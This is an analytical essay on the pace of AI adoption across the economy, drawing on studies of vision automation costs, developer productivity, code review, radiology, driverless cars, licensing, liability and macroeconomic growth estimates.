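In 2024 Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how often that would be the case for computer vision, software that interprets images. Their method had four steps:

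1. They picked out 420 tasks in the O*NET database that consist of looking at something, such as checking that a tray contains the right items.
2. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be to keep the job.
3. They estimated the cost of building a system with that accuracy and running it for five years.
4. They compared this with what firms of different sizes pay people for the time they spend on the task.

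Their example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients is about 6% of their job, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year. A full system would cost about $1.8 million to set up and $243,000 a year to maintain, excluding data and computing. The cheapest version they considered, which assumes that data and computing are free, would still cost $165,000 to set up and $123,000 a year to maintain. Under their assumptions about interest and staff benefits, a firm would need about 38 bakers to justify the cheapest version and about 150 to justify the full one.

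Most firms are too small to automate vision tasks profitably. Svanberg and colleagues found that, at the prices of the time, firms could profitably automate only 23% of vision tasks, measured by the pay that went to them. Vision tasks made up 1.6% of all pay in American non-farm businesses, so the tasks worth automating made up about 0.4%. The 23% share rose to 49% with a cheaper system, and to 88% if a single system could do each task for the whole economy. However, they doubted that any vendor could sign up so many firms quickly or get them to share their data.

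Those figures describe the early 2020s. Chen notes that AI models have since become cheaper to run, but this would have changed the 2024 estimate little, because an hour of computing already cost only about 40 cents and engineering cost far more. The more important change for a bakery is that general-purpose models can now judge a photograph without custom training, so the bakery may need a subscription instead of an engineering project. Svanberg and colleagues expected this to help with some tasks but not with others, such as recognising one manufacturer's own spare parts, because no outside developer would have the data.

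A successor study, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, lets firms automate part of a task. It finds that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating at the level of the firm, mostly through partial automation. (The two studies model the choice differently, so the fall from 23% doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive.)

Partial automation is often cheapest because the last few errors are so expensive to remove. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues used, halving a system's error rate takes roughly 300 times as much data. A firm may therefore buy a system that handles the easy cases and pay a person to deal with the rest. The figure is uncertain because about 40% of the tasks need an accuracy above 95%, and the formula isn't based on data from systems that accurate. Li and colleagues think partial automation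 will often be permanent rather than a step towards full automation. That seems most likely where each firm pays for its own system. In their model, when many firms share the cost, firms automate the large majority of each task they automate at all.

### Who checks the work

The later steps are easiest to observe in software, because developers' tools record them. Developers usually change a program by submitting a *pull request*, a set of changes that colleagues review before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

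The company took ten months to reach the target, although it put no limit on spending on AI tools. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this growth may have had causes other than AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Two stricter methods give an average gain nearer 15%, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising for months.

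Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%. Spending on Claude Code per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. The bill is still small next to a developer's salary, but the increase shows that a firm's AI spending can climb steeply even as the cost of running a given model falls.

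The company's main difficulty was reviewing the code. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

So the company got past the bottleneck largely by having people check less. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues could not measure outages, hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain. Other firms could copy the policy quickly if the code is sound, but otherwise the company has postponed some of its costs.

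### From code to software that people use

A pull request is only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people would have been using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person and agents that work alone.

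| Measure | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is:

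output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

The −3 comes from their estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is 0.25, which means that neither is a good substitute for the other. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. In this version, an AI that wrote code even faster would add almost nothing, but one that could take over reviewing and releasing might add a lot.

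The extra software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also excludes software that firms write for their own use, which might account for many of the benefits.

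### How much faster people feel

Many claims about productivity come from asking people how much AI helps them, and METR has found large errors in the answers. In early 2025, it ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it, according to the blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

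METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, of newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it cannot tell from the trial by how much.

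People can also save a lot of time on work of little value. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, although the project barely needed one. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

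Time savings on selected tasks also exaggerate the overall gain because they leave out the work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes half of someone's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, so the person is only about 1.8 times as productive.

Productivity gains in other occupations also tend to be smaller outside controlled conditions. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials, 15% to 30% in field experiments, and generally less where researchers observed ordinary workplaces. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. A forecaster who relied on workers' impressions or laboratory trials would therefore probably expect an economic impact too soon.

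### The drop-in worker

All of these tools need a person to direct them or check what they do. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks real AGI would not face the same delays. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls economic diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities", where "cope" means a comforting excuse.

His argument uses a thought experiment, an AI that joins a firm in the way a remote employee does. People often call this a drop-in worker. The argument goes roughly like this:

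1. Firms take on strangers all the time, and many are useful within weeks.
2. An AI as able as a person would be easier to take on. It could read the firm's messages and documents within minutes and learn from the firm's other AIs. Hiring a person is a gamble, but a firm could order another copy of an AI that had already proved itself.
3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would willingly spend trillions on such an AI.
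4. Firms spend nowhere near that much.
5. So current systems are not as able as people.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks large companies have not transformed their work with AI because it lacks abilities they need, chiefly learning on the job. In a 2025 thread quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he rejected the explanation that their managers are too stodgy. Employees do many things each day that depend on judgement and on what they have learned at that firm, and no fixed set of skills covers them all. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that this was a major obstacle. Patel nevertheless expects AGI within a decade or two. He thinks the capability will arrive later than many people in the industry expect and then spread quickly.

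One reply is that an AI lacks context that nobody has written down, such as which supplier always bills twice. A new bookkeeper lacks it too, but she asks a colleague and remembers the answer. If an AI had the same chance and forgot by the next month, Patel would be right to call that a missing skill. The firm would be responsible for the delay if it never let the AI talk to the colleague.

Trust is a better reason to expect a lag. Employers have long experience of how people go wrong, as well as references and probation periods, but they know less about how AI goes wrong. A mistake that one new employee would make in one office might also happen in a thousand offices on the same day if they all used copies of the same system. But firms could share evidence about a system's record, so they would not each have to build trust from nothing.

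Firms also want somebody to be accountable. Employees have a reason to take care because they may lose their jobs if they are careless. A manager who cannot hold an AI responsible in the same way will probably want to check its work, and legal liability is another reason to check. A vendor could reduce the worry by guaranteeing the work, as outside contractors sometimes do.

Patel's argument also likens changing a whole firm to hiring one employee. A company that doubled its staff in a month would run short of managers, reviewers and customers, however able the newcomers were. It could avoid this by using AI only to fill vacancies, but if a fifth of its staff left each year, spread evenly across jobs, it would take about five years for two thirds of the jobs to fall vacant. Firms could go faster by dismissing people, and new firms could start with AI in most jobs, but even a perfect drop-in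 worker might take years to replace most employees.

The argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of the present than as a forecast. Current systems' results on the Remote Labor Index show that they are not drop-in workers, but it doesn't follow that the lag after AGI would be negligible. The third premise also requires the AI to cost less than the people it replaces, and the first AGI might not.

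### Skill outside coding and mathematics

The economist Robin Hanson also blames missing skills but expects a much longer delay. In November 2026 he argued that AI has made its fastest gains in coding and mathematics, plausibly because the answers are easy to verify, and that it has done little to improve most other jobs. He compares this to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live on selling mathematical advice. He thinks that even an AI that rapidly improved itself at coding and mathematics would take decades to spread through the economy, because it could not learn most other jobs much faster.

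Hanson and Patel disagree about what it will take to fill the gap. Patel imagines a system that can learn any job once it can learn on the job at all. Hanson doubts that intelligence consists of a few general tricks, so he expects developers will have to do a lot of separate work on each kind of task.

Hanson argues that the gains are small even in software because the total pay of software engineers has not noticeably risen, whereas economists would expect it to rise if AI had made them much more productive. This evidence is weak, because total pay rises with productivity only if customers want enough extra software, and Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the use of new apps. Capable coding agents are also so recent that many firms have not yet been through a full round of pay reviews and hiring plans with them. His point about other jobs is more persuasive, but AI may soon gain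 the missing skills, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in eight months.

### Telling a lag from a missing skill

Rising output at one firm does not show which explanation is right, because the firm learns to use AI at the same time as the models improve. He and colleagues tried to separate the two by estimating the effect of three model releases and, as a check, of an imaginary release in August 2025. The imaginary release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from better models. A firm could find out by keeping some teams on an old model for a year. If those teams' output kept rising, the firm had not yet been making full use of the old model.

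New firms would provide another test, since they have no old procedures to change and no staff to retrain. If AI can already do most office work and reorganisation is the obstacle, start-ups should be able to operate with far fewer people and undercut established companies. If start-ups hire the same mix of people as established companies, AI probably cannot do those jobs yet.

The most direct test would imitate an ordinary hire. Researchers could find a hundred firms that need a remote bookkeeper, and give half of them a person and half an AI. Both would get the same access to records, the same colleagues to question and the same hours of supervision. After six months, outside accountants would grade the books without knowing whether a person or an AI had kept them. If the AI did worse, it would lack a skill that the job needs. If it did as well for less money, and most firms were still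 advertising for human bookkeepers two years later, the delay would be a real lag between capability and deployment.

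## Regulation, licensing, liability and public acceptance

Even if an AI could do a bookkeeper's job as well as a new employee, businesses might have to wait to use it that way. A regulator may have to approve it, or the law may reserve the work for people with a licence. Insurers may refuse to cover its mistakes, unions may bargain to keep it out, and customers or voters may not want it. Narayanan and Kapoor have obstacles like these in mind when they argue that institutions set the pace of diffusion.

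### How each obstacle adds time

Approval rules delay the first sale because a developer has to collect evidence, submit it and wait for an answer. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports the engineer René Vidal's estimate that a medical AI tool could take around eight years to get through development, clinical testing and approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Developers would have to do much of that work anyway, so the rules themselves add less than eight years. The delay can recur, because a developer that retrains an approved model generally needs a new approval (Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*). This helps to keep medical products behind the best models.

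The rules can also be late. The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and credit scoring. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it has moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. Developers can sell in the meantime without meeting the new duties, though a cautious hospital might wait until it knows what those duties will require.

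Licences, by contrast, restrict who may do the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* shows that 21.6% of employed Americans held a licence in 2025. The share was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians, 59.8% in legal occupations and 48.3% in education, but only 8.9% in office and administrative support and 6.4% in computing. Some people hold a licence that their current job doesn't require, so the share who need one is probably a little lower.

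A licensing rule could last for decades, but it may protect fewer jobs than it seems to. Suppose a licence holder takes 20 minutes to write a report and four minutes to check and sign one that an AI has written. The profession would then need a fifth of the hours for the same output, without any change in the law.

Liability delays deployment because insurers set their prices from past claims, and a new technology has none. AI also makes claims more likely to arrive together. Imagine 1,000 hospitals that each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost always pay between $3 million and $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same software and a single defect would affect all of them, the expected cost is still $10 million, but it now consists of a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. Many insurers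 would rather exclude the risk than hold that much money in reserve.

Employment law and union contracts mostly slow the replacement of existing staff. A contract covering American ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts bars fully automated equipment until 2030. In 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI alone to decide to fire someone. The ban restricts the use of AI as a manager, but a human manager can presumably still dismiss a bookkeeper because software now does the work. New firms can avoid most of this delay because they have no existing staff to replace.

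These delays overlap. If a hospital needs three years to get a tool approved and two years to reorganise around it, and can do both at once, the total is three years. Forecasters who add up every delay will therefore overestimate the total, unless each step has to wait for the one before.

### Radiology since 2016

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists and that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The second statement was a forecast of capability, while the advice about training made sense only if hospitals would then deploy the systems quickly. People now tend to remember the forecast and the advice as one claim. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, for example, describes Hinton as predicting that computers would replace radiologists within five years.

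AI outperformed radiologists on a narrow test as early as 2017, when a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa. Developers then brought many products to market. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,430 authorisations of AI devices by the end of 2025, of which 1,094 were in radiology. The FDA authorised fewer than two AI devices a year before 2015, but 331 in 2025. Its list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

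The number of radiologists also kept rising. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* and Imaging Technology News (2024) report different counts.

| Measure in the United States | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists (AuntMinnie) | 34,328 in 2010 | 38,306 in 2022 | +12% |
| Radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the public insurer for older people (Imaging Technology News) | 30,723 in 2014 | 36,024 in 2023 | +17% |
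| Training positions (AuntMinnie) | 1,090 in 2010 | 1,449 in 2025 | +33% |

Mousa puts radiologists' average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48% above the 2015 figure. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that decade, so most of the increase was inflation, but radiologists' income still rose in real terms. AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth* reports a figure of $571,000 from a different survey.

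Weaknesses in the tools explain a lot of this. Most models detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals, partly because hospitals use different equipment. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

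Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI had taken over all of that and the other work per patient had stayed the same, each radiologist could have handled about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). Demand could grow enough to use that extra capacity. When hospitals switched from film to digital images, results came back faster and doctors ordered more scans, and the amount of imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. AI could replace more of the work of radiologists who read scans remotely all day.

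### Rules, payment and liability in radiology

The FDA treats imaging software that assists a doctor differently from software that works alone. The maker of an assistive tool usually only has to show that the tool is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, a streamlined route known as 510(k). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 approved AI devices took this route. The makers of autonomous tools have to show that the software will reject any image it cannot read safely. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, may work without a doctor, but only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with that damage and who have two photographs of sufficient quality.

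Regulatory approval does not seem to have been the main obstacle to radiologists' use of AI. Hundreds of assistive tools have been approved, but Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that only about half of American radiologists use AI at all. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of respondents who had started using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Payment rules can speed up adoption even when a tool is poor. The FDA approved early computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 more for each mammogram they read with it, and by 2010 they were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Some newer tools also have payment codes, including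 the lung and heart scan products described in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company press release.

Liability matters most for autonomous tools. More than 38% of radiologists in a 2024 survey had faced a malpractice suit, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). Malpractice policies now often cover a diagnosis only if a licensed physician has reviewed it, and the insurer Berkley offers an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR promises to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they use it exactly as the label prescribes. Liability therefore doesn't have to rule out autonomous software, but someone has to be confident enough in the product to pay for its mistakes.

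The evidence suggests that events departed from Hinton's advice mostly because the tools were limited and much of radiologists' work isn't reading scans. Rising demand also kept radiologists busy. Rules and liability have mattered less so far because few tools were good enough for either to be what held them back, but this could soon change for routine screening.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told other hospital executives in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* describes his plan, in which AI would read breast scans first and radiologists would check only those it found abnormal. Another hospital chief, David Lubarsky, said that for women not at high risk,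 his system's negative results were wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

That figure is less informative than it sounds, because most women who are screened do not have cancer. If 50 in 10,000 do, three wrong negatives would mean the system misses about 6% of cancers. If only 20 do, it misses about 15%. The figure also does not show how many healthy women the system would send for further tests.

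Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that AI-only reading would immediately lead to harm and death. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department called the idea unrealistic. Doctors Council (2026), a union whose members work in Katz's hospitals, also objected. Radiologists know more about the work than hospital executives, but they also have more to lose. Hospitals could settle much of the argument with a trial in which AI and radiologists read the same scans and researchers later count the cancers each missed.

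There is also a medical case for using both a radiologist and an AI. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives a hypothetical in which an AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. If their misses were independent, the two together would overlook only 0.5%. But in practice the machine's output influences people. In a 2004 trial, specialists reading mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. A law requiring a doctor to check every scan therefore doesn't guarantee that the doctor will catch the machine's mistakes.

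### Driverless cars

Driverless cars took much longer to become a product than to get permission. The table follows Waymo, which began as a project inside Google.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | Five robot vehicles finish a 132-mile desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA |
| October 2015 | A Google car carries a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in it |
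| December 2018 | Waymo starts selling rides near Phoenix, with a person ready to take over |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides with no human driver to the public in Phoenix |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco |
| May 2024 | Waymo provides 50,000 paid rides a week |
| March 2026 | Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities |
| October 2026 | Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars |

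The two weekly ride figures come from Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, and the fleet size comes from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

Fifteen years passed between the desert race and a paid driverless service open to the public. The law caused very little of that delay. Arizona had encouraged companies to test there since 2015, and by late 2017 Waymo was driving on the state's public roads with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo took almost three more years to open the service to everyone. The pandemic interrupted the service for some months, but the company spent most of that time making the cars reliable enough.

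California was stricter. Waymo's employees were taking driverless rides in San Francisco from March 2022, but the company didn't get permission to charge the public for them until 17 months later. Waymo used some of that time to improve the service. Even if the regulator caused the whole wait, it was only about 8% of the time between the desert race and that permission.

Waymo's rival Cruise received the same permission on the same day. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding the robotaxi business. If the regulator had approved both companies sooner, there would have been more Cruise cars on the road as well as more Waymo cars.

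Waymo's growth now seems to depend mainly on building and running a fleet. Its paid rides rose tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six and a half months. According to unnamed sources, it plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would require the fleet to double every six months. The company also needs depots and remote staff. Its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

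500,000 rides a week is 26 million a year, about 0.2% of the 13.5 billion trips Uber completed worldwide in 2025. More than five years after the first paid driverless service opened to the public, the effect on transport as a whole was still tiny. Legal barriers could matter more once the company has enough cars to enter every large city, since some states and cities may refuse to let it operate.

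### Practising law and medicine without a licence

American states forbid people to practise law without a licence, although they define legal practice differently. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI tell a defendant in traffic court what to say through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan after state bar officials warned him that he might be prosecuted. It is unclear whether the law held back a working product, because the Federal Trade Commission later found that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one. The company paid $193,000 to settle the commission's case.

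Several states have also restricted AI in medicine. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI and barred therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, though they may still use it for administrative work. In California, a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another qualified professional makes the decision.

These laws restrict what companies can sell much more than what people can do. Someone who asks a general chatbot about a tenancy dispute or a panic attack gets an answer without anyone having to claim that it is legal advice or therapy. As a result, individuals may use AI widely for these purposes while law firms and clinics use it little.

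Utah, by contrast, began a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and leaves out those most open to abuse. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may renew medicines in that class on its own, and the company has insurance that covers the AI's mistakes.

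Renewing a prescription is a fairly easy first task for AI, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine. Still, Utah's pilot deals with licensing, evidence and insurance together. The state could move quickly because a 2024 law lets a state office relax particular rules for companies that test AI under supervision. If other states copied the law, the legal delay for simple medical tasks might fall from years to months.

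### What people say and what they use

In the American Automobile Association's survey of early 2025, 61% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car and only 13% said they would trust one. Waymo's rides grew tenfold over roughly the same period. This growth was possible despite the widespread fear because 13% of American drivers is about 30 million people, far more than a few thousand cars could serve. Public fear will probably limit the use of driverless cars only when companies run out of willing passengers.

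People may also object to AI in one role and accept it in another. Seth says that patients largely prefer AI as a second reader of their scans rather than as a replacement for the radiologist. In a 2026 survey by the medical network Doximity, 66% of physicians used AI daily or weekly, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. More than a quarter of respondents to a 2026 American Medical Association survey had received no training about AI.

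Public attitudes matter more in politics than in the market, because a product can succeed with a small minority of customers, but a hostile majority of voters can have it banned for everyone. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Some of the concerned half surely use chatbots, and they could keep using them while voting for a candidate who promised to keep AI out of hospitals. Rising use is therefore weak evidence that the public will accept wider use.

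### Whether the law is the main constraint

The law cannot be the main constraint on AI adoption in the economy as a whole at present. Almost four fifths of employed Americans have no occupational licence, and most office work needs no regulator's approval. If the law were the main constraint, AI should have spread nearly everywhere outside medicine, law and a few other fields, but only about a quarter of American firms told the Census Bureau in October 2026 that they had used it in the previous two weeks. Office and administrative support employs 16.4 million people, 91% of them without a licence, and most of that work still involves a person.

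Programmers rarely need a licence, and they have adopted AI unusually fast. That fits the view that light regulation speeds adoption, but AI is also unusually good at programming, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

Content moderation is closer to full automation. Machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Mousa. The work needs no licence, but other conditions also favour automation. One company controls the whole process, a single mistake usually does little harm, and there are far too many posts for people to read.

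The law is likely to cause a larger share of the delay as AI improves. A ban on AI diagnosis has no effect while no hospital would trust AI to diagnose patients, but once the tool is good enough, the ban may be the only thing preventing its use. The law's small effect on driverless cars before 2020 is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a system that already does a doctor's job well.

Competition between states and countries could shorten the legal delay. Arizona gave Waymo a place to show that its service worked, and Utah may do the same for prescriptions. A company can also do bookkeeping or programming in a country that allows it and sell the results elsewhere. Medicine and transport are harder to move, because the patient's state decides who may treat them and a taxi has to be where its passenger is. In these fields, a permissive state can provide a strict one with evidence but with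 little of the service itself.

Companies may also find strictly regulated markets too valuable to avoid. California made Waymo wait longer than Arizona did, but Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That weekly figure equals 71% of the national total Waymo had announced in March.

### Protection and lost benefits

Early mammogram software gives good reason for caution. Radiologists adopted it quickly, with official encouragement, and women had unnecessary biopsies as a result. Seth says that without a radiologist nobody is clearly responsible for a mistake, since the hospital, the doctor and the vendor could each blame the others. He works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and so benefits if they stay, but patients would still need to know who is responsible.

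The opposing view is that the present arrangements already harm patients. Radiologists make errors on an estimated 3% to 5% of images, or about 40 million a year worldwide. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said that replacing radiologists with AI would be "a game-changer" for it. The possible harm from delay is easier to see with driverless cars. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and had half as many deaths per mile, they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. A one-year delay would therefore mean about 2,000 more deaths, though no one could tell which deaths the delay had caused.

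Delaying a product protects people only if someone uses the time to test whether it works, and American medical regulation often doesn't require this. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a review of 1,357 devices, only three of which researchers had evaluated for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested assessing devices based on generative AI somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, by testing their knowledge and then supervising their work with patients. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would bring useful tools to patients sooner, but it would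 protect patients only if hospitals reported failures and the agency could withdraw a bad device quickly. The paper sets no policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes, so developers still have to plan for the existing rules.

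## From wide use to economic transformation

Even after regulators have approved AI and firms have reorganised around it, the economy might grow at close to its usual rate. The growth rate depends on how much AI eventually adds to output and how many years that takes.

### Levels and growth rates

People are bad at judging growth rates, so Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years and then working out the rate.

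| Annual growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the current rate) | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 9.7% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

Doubling everyone's income in 15 years would be a huge change, yet it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth is unlikely to reach that rate immediately. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% for the next ten to double income within the same 15 years.

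The speed of adoption determines how many years the gain is spread over. A one-time doubling of output due to AI works out to average growth of 2.3% a year if it takes 30 years, or 14.9% a year if it takes five. Economists who agree on how much AI will ultimately raise output could therefore still disagree about whether growth will be explosive.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In the 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. That is the total gain, so it adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year. (AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives the total as 0.71%.) He multiplied three numbers:

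| Factor | Estimate | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Capability |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | Adoption |
| Average cost saving on each of those tasks | 14.4% | Both |

Multiplying the first two figures gives 4.6% of tasks, and a 14.4% cost saving on those tasks comes to 0.66% overall. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision. The 14.4% comes from early trials in which AI cut labour costs by about 27%, on tasks where labour was a little over half of the total cost. This saving depends on capability, because a better system saves more time, and on adoption, because how people use the system also affects how much it saves.

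Critics can object to all three numbers. The exposure figure is based on what people thought language models could do in 2023. The profitability figure is for computer vision and may not apply well to chatbots. The trials tested assistants that helped people work faster, whereas a system that did the whole task could save far more than 27% of the labour. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which might be AI's largest contributions.

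Much more optimistic numbers still don't produce an explosion, though. If 60% of tasks were exposed, firms could profitably automate 70% of those and the average saving was 40%, productivity would rise by about 17% over ten years. That is 25 times Acemoglu's estimate but only 1.6% a year. (The method is designed for small changes, so it becomes less reliable with numbers this large.)

Acemoglu also distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, where it is difficult to tell whether someone has done the job well. According to AI Frontiers, he expects AI to help little with hard tasks and workers to move into them. The economy would then depend increasingly on the work that AI improves least.

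### Weak links

A weak link is a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot replace it. For example, imagine an economy in which half the tasks are office work and half are physical work. A is productivity in office work and B is productivity in physical work:

output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then improves office work and leaves physical work unchanged.

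| Productivity in office work (A) | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| Infinite | 2 |

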